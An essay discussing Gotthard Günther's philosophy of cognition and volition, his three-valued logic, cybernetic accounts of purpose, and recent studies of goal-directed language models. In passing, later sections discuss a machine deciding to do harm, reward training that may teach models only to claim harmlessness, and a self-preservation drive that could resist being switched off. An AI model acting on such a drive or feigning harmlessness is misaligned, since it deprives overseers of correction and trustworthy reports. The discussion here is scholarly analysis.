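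He lists these implications in order of decreasing "logical strength," from KKK to DDD, as in the table. Only KKD and DDK are equally strong. The strengths represent the degrees of dominance he finds in any real mixture of cognition and volition.

Günther says he means strength in the sense of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and of von Foerster, but he doesn't state a measure. We can reproduce his order by adding up the 2s and 3s in each row and ignoring the 1s, which gives totals of 8, 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 2, with the tie in the right place. But if we instead add up how far each value lies above 1, KDK ties with DKK, and KDD ties with DKD, which Günther rules out. So his order depends on using the numbers as quantities, although he introduced them as arbitrary labels. He also doesn't match any of the eight implications to an actual state of a subject, so we can't tell whether Hamlet's hesitation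 should count as KDD or DKD.

Günther nevertheless concludes from the weakest implication that a three-valued logic never describes a universe entirely without subjects. In two-valued logic, the implication derived from "or" is 1 in every case. He interprets this as a universe without subjects, because no side dominates. With three values, the implication derived from DDD still contains a single 2. But a packing machine could use the same table to sort apples into three grades, and nobody would attribute subjectivity to it. And one of Leitgeb's 19,683 three-valued operations is 1 in every case, like the two-valued implication.

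Günther also uses implication to derive an exchange relation from an ordered one. In classical logic, "$p$ implies $q$" and "$q$ implies $p$" together make an equivalence, in which $p$ and $q$ are interchangeable. He expects each of his implications to produce its own equivalence, but the weakest one doesn't, because it makes 1 equivalent to both 2 and 3 without making 2 equivalent to 3.

Günther admits that he has described the calculus of proemial relations "only in the most abstract terms." He writes that a finished version would have to specify which equivalence each exchange is based on and how strong each order is. The essay gives no axioms or rules of proof for the calculus.

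### A version with axioms

Leitgeb later supplied axioms for a logic that he calls an interpretation of Günther's. He starts with several "universes," each with its own version of true and false, rather than adding new truth values to a single logic. Suppose one computer program counts 1 as true and 2 as false, while another counts 2 as true and 3 as false. If a statement they share has the value 1, the first program might respond by giving another statement the value 2, meaning false. The second program can't use the 1, and it treats the 2 as true. As long as shared values link all the universes, the statements derivable from Leitgeb's axioms are exactly those that always come out true in at least one universe.

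This gives KKD a clear meaning as an ordinary "and" for both programs. The circle appears only when someone compares 1 with 3, which neither program does by itself. The Moscow logician Alexander Zinovyev, whom Leitgeb quotes, had already described Günther's logic as connecting levels of knowledge that each obey two-valued logic. Zinovyev also criticized the system harshly, and Kaehr (2003) recalls in *Cyberphilosophy* that Günther had to respond.

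But Leitgeb's universes belong to different people or machines, so they fit the relation between I and Thou, which Günther set aside early in the essay, much better than the relation between knowing and willing in a solitary subject. The two programs in the example differ in what they treat as true, but neither has a will.

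## What the theory says about goal-directed machines

Günther did not think that the computers of his time had a will. At the end of *Cognition and Volition*, he writes that even a machine like the ILLIAC IV imitates only the workings of a universe without subjects. The ILLIAC IV, designed by engineers at his university, was one of the fastest computers of the 1970s, and its 64 processors carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data. He thought more speed would not bring such a machine closer to a will, because it still couldn't distinguish its own operations from the things they referred to.

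He adds that nothing more is possible "for the time being," since nobody has a theory of subjectivity that an engineer could turn into an algorithm. He treats the absence of computers that think like people as the best proof that science lacks an exact theory of thinking. This assumes that engineers need the theory first, but steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before physicists could explain them with thermodynamics, and the engineers who train language models don't work out in advance how the models will reason.

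Günther allows for an artificial will. He calls it a legitimate object of "cybernetic design" because he holds that the whole world, including its subjects, is determined. He also cites a 1956 paper by McCulloch on ethical robots, and considers such robots possible on the grounds that a moral decision extends a physical event into more complex patterns. He comes no closer than this to the question of how a machine with a will should behave, and he doesn't discuss dangers from machines or how people might control them.

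### Deciding without a self

Günther reaches a different verdict in *Maschine, Seele und Weltgeschichte* ("Machine, Soul and World History"), an essay from the 1980 volume of his collected papers. He is replying to Oswald Spengler, who had predicted that Western culture would die and that people would sink back into an existence without history. Günther answers that the computer gives history a new task. Computers learn, test theorems and make decisions, all of which people used to regard as signs of a soul. He argues that once a machine does these things, we see that they always belonged to the world of things and that we can learn nothing about the self from them. No serious cyberneticist, he says, would conclude that a computer has a self or ever could have one.

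Günther distinguishes between performing the functions of consciousness and having consciousness. He says that a machine can do the first, but that a machine that has consciousness is a contradiction in terms, and that this will hold for every future theory of machines. One of his examples is memory. A traditionally educated person may grant that a computer stores data but deny that it recollects anything. The engineer in Günther's example replies, following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that either word only means that an observer can't see the whole system. Someone who could see its complete present state could predict its behavior without mentioning its past.

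The distinction partly reconciles the two essays. Engineers might design a will, meaning a mechanism that decides based on an image of the world, without creating a self. But *Cognition and Volition* treats volition as one of the two sides of subjectivity. If a machine can decide without any subjectivity, either that claim is wrong or "deciding" means something different in the two essays. The later argument also means that no machine could refute Günther's position, because anything a machine can do would count as never having been subjective.

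Günther's attitude to this work changes too. In the earlier essay he is "vigorously opposed" to the aim of turning life processes completely back into objects. In the later one he welcomes the transfer of one mental function after another to machines, because it removes false ideas from our picture of ourselves. He can hold both views only because he thinks the transfer will never be complete.

Günther gives no real argument that a built system can't have a self, and his own view of nature makes such an argument hard to construct. If living systems arose from lifeless surroundings through a single causal chain, matter has become a subject at least once. He would need to explain why evolution could produce a subject but engineers can't. His account of I and Thou also holds that we know another mind only by the decisions we attribute to it, and a machine's behavior could give us the same kind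 of evidence.

The later essay treats people's fear of computers as a spiritual matter. Günther thinks that people shaped by the old European culture sense a threat to their innermost possession, and he contrasts them with Isaac Asimov, whose stories present the robot as humanity's best friend. Günther doesn't consider a machine that pursues a harmful goal, but if deciding doesn't require a self, a machine wouldn't need one to decide to do harm.

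### Purpose as feedback

The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow gave cybernetics its basic account of goals in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They called behavior purposeful if it was directed at a final condition, such as contact with a target. A homing torpedo picks up signals from a ship and uses the difference between its course and the ship's position to correct its steering. A cat chasing a mouse does something more complicated, because it runs toward where the mouse will be. The account also helped to explain why some patients with damage to the cerebellum overshoot more and more as they lift a glass to their mouth, much as a badly adjusted steering mechanism swings from side to side.

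The cat example makes it harder for Günther to dismiss this kind of feedback as too crude to describe a subject. The cat acts on where it expects the mouse to be, which looks like a simple case of his own image-induced causality.

Günther would have a better case against the torpedo's goal. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow remark that we voluntarily choose a purpose rather than a movement, so their model explains how movements serve a purpose but not how anyone chooses one. The torpedo never has to decide whether to pursue the ship, so it never faces the kind of open alternative that Günther associates with volition.

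The English cyberneticist Gordon Pask widened the concept of a goal in a 1969 paper that distinguished two kinds of system. Only a designer or observer can state the goals of the first kind, such as a thermostat. The second kind, such as a human assistant, can be asked in a language to adopt a goal and can describe its goals in return. Today's language-model agents, which take a written request and carry it out in many steps, also behave like the second kind. Pask's idea suits Günther's I and Thou better than the torpedo does, because two parties can settle on a goal in conversation. Günther would still ask whether the machine can tell the words of the request from what they are about.

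### Beliefs and utilities

Decision theory describes an agent by two functions. A probability function $P$ gives the strength of its beliefs about the state of the world, and a utility function $U$ gives the value it attaches to each outcome. The agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)$$

Suppose a hiker on a summit believes the probability of a storm is 0.2. Staying is worth 10 to her in good weather and −100 in a storm, and going down is worth 0. Staying then has an expected utility of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$, so she goes down. If a new forecast changes her belief and lowers the probability to 0.05, the expected utility of staying rises to 4.5 and she stays, even though what she wants is the same as before.

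Some engineers build this separation into their designs. Vogd and Harth, in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (2023), describe a plan by the computer scientist Yann LeCun for an autonomous machine. One module predicts the state of the world after each possible series of actions. Another, the cost module, converts each prediction into a single number that represents the machine's discomfort. Part of this module can learn to predict future costs, but the basic costs, which correspond to things like pain and hunger, are fixed. The machine then picks the actions with the lowest expected cost.

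Günther would object that this brings back the two separate faculties. Decision theorists have a good reply, because they needn't say that the two functions are separate parts of the agent. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage derived both from a single pattern of preferences between actions. Choices alone may not even settle where belief ends and desire begins. For any positive numbers $k(s)$,

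$$P(s)\,U(a,s) = \bigl[P(s)\,k(s)\bigr]\left[\frac{U(a,s)}{k(s)}\right]$$

After rescaling the new probabilities to add up to 1, we get an agent with different beliefs and desires who makes all the same choices. The hiker may go down because she thinks a storm is fairly likely, or because she thinks it unlikely but dreads it more. Savage excludes such cases by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state of the world.

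This is more exact than anything Günther writes in his essay about cognition and volition as two sides of one activity. It also shows why the distinction is useful, since a forecast should change the hiker's beliefs but not her desires. Günther has no comparable rule for what changes when a system learns something.

Günther would also dispute the single utility scale, which has no room for circular preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) provides some evidence on this from machines. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices formed circles less often, and for the largest models the probability of a circle was below 1%. A single ranking therefore describes these models' stated preferences quite well, though choosing between descriptions of outcomes is not the same as acting.

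### Intelligence and final goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A very intelligent machine might therefore have making paperclips as its only final goal. This is why many researchers don't expect machines to become benevolent simply by becoming more intelligent.

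Günther's thesis is compatible with this, even though it treats knowing and willing as one activity. He argues only that thought needs *some* will to keep it going, which doesn't fix what the thinker wills. A programmer can make a chess program try to lose instead of win by reversing the sign of its evaluations. The program still searches the same positions just as deeply, and it still needs something to keep it searching. A paperclip-making machine would also have a reason to go on thinking, since thinking helps it make paperclips.

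Bostrom's view conflicts with the older one that Günther attributes to Socrates, that wrongdoing is only a mistake in knowledge. If that were true of every possible mind, a machine that knew enough would also want what is good. Günther denies that reason controls the will, so on this point he and Bostrom are fairly close.

### Robots, loops and upbringing

Later writers have used Günther's ideas, or ideas close to them, to ask what a machine would need to act for itself. Von Goldammer and Paul argue in *Autonomie in Biologie und Technik* (1995) that a robot that fastens screws in a car factory has no environment of its own. An observer can see where the robot ends and the car body begins, but for the robot, the screws and the path to the car are just parts of its program. An autonomous system, by contrast, regulates its own regulation. Von Goldammer and Paul consider this incompatible with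 Wiener's feedback, which describes a system by inputs and outputs that an observer has chosen.

They define cognition as a system's ability to distinguish itself from its environment by its own effort. A robot with this ability would know, for instance, not to unscrew itself. They thought no robot had it yet and that adding neural networks would not help. For Günther, however, a system has to maintain this distinction by itself only in volition, so what they call cognition is closer to what he calls will.

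Ten years later, in *Autonomous Systems*, von Goldammer, Kennedy and colleagues (2005) classed neural networks as "mono-contextural," meaning that a single logical standpoint is enough to describe them. They held that such descriptions are always hierarchical. The classification would also apply to language models, which are neural networks. But it concerns how one describes a system rather than what the system can do, so nothing a language model achieves could be evidence against it.

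Simon turns the theory into a loop that runs from the environment through cognition to the subject, and from there through volition back to the environment. He is interested in the gap between knowledge and behavior, as when people know that a habit harms the environment and keep it up. This gap is hard to explain if, as Günther holds, knowing and willing are the same activity. Simon also asks what Günther's "higher structural complexity" could mean, and suggests that the subject thinks about future circumstances that it can't read off from objective facts. This is helpful, but prediction isn't enough for a will, because weather models also make predictions without having desires.

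Writing when GPT-4 was new, the sociologists Vogd and Harth think that a robot which observes its surroundings and foresees the effects of its own behavior must have at least a basic model of itself and the world. They say that such a robot could already begin to reflect, in Günther's sense, on things and on itself, and they ask whether subjectivity might be only a small step further. In his later essay, Günther argues that it is not.

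On the will, Vogd and Harth rely more on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and on comparisons with bringing up children. Metzinger argues that artificial systems pursue their builders' goals rather than their own, because programmers set those goals and the systems have no history in which goals of their own could have formed. Vogd and Harth then turn to alignment, which means making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. A common method rewards a model for answers that people prefer. They ask whether a model rewarded for saying it would never harm anyone learns not to harm people or only not to say that it would. They would prefer machines that take part in a community because they "want" to and that can give reasons for saying no.

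They are also wary of giving machines a drive to preserve themselves, since people may want to be able to switch them off. In Günther's theory, however, a living system acts of its own accord because it needs to maintain itself. A machine with a will in this sense would have something very like the drive they want to leave out. Nothing in his theory makes a will considerate of others either, so the machine would have to learn this from its upbringing.

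### Recent experiments with language models

Researchers have since begun to measure how language models pursue goals. The connection between Günther's theory and the two studies below is this report's own, as the studies were not designed to test the theory.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They measured each model's abilities on smaller subtasks, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compared that estimate with its actual result. By this measure, a model that scored 60 when it could be expected to score 80 would be less goal-directed than a weaker model that scored 50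 using all its abilities. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their levels were fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts changed them only moderately.

This comes close to Günther's claim that thought needs a will to think, because it separates being able to think something through from actually doing so. But a shortfall can have other causes, such as losing track of a long task. The researchers also supplied the goal, so the study measures how well a model pursues a goal it was given, while Günther's volition begins where the surroundings leave open what to do.

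Stefan Szeider came nearer to that situation in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025). In 18 runs, he gave agents based on six models a memory and feedback from their own earlier output, but no task. Some agents carried out projects over many cycles, some investigated their own thinking, and some developed theories about their own nature. Certain models kept to one of these three patterns in every run.

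An environment without a task is roughly what Günther means by a neutral one, and the agents did act in it. But the software kept prompting the models for output, and, like the tie-breaking program, they had nothing to gain or lose. A better test would let an agent stop without penalty and see whether it kept acting to maintain itself. Even if it did, Günther, going by his later essay, would conclude only that self-maintenance also belongs to the world of things.
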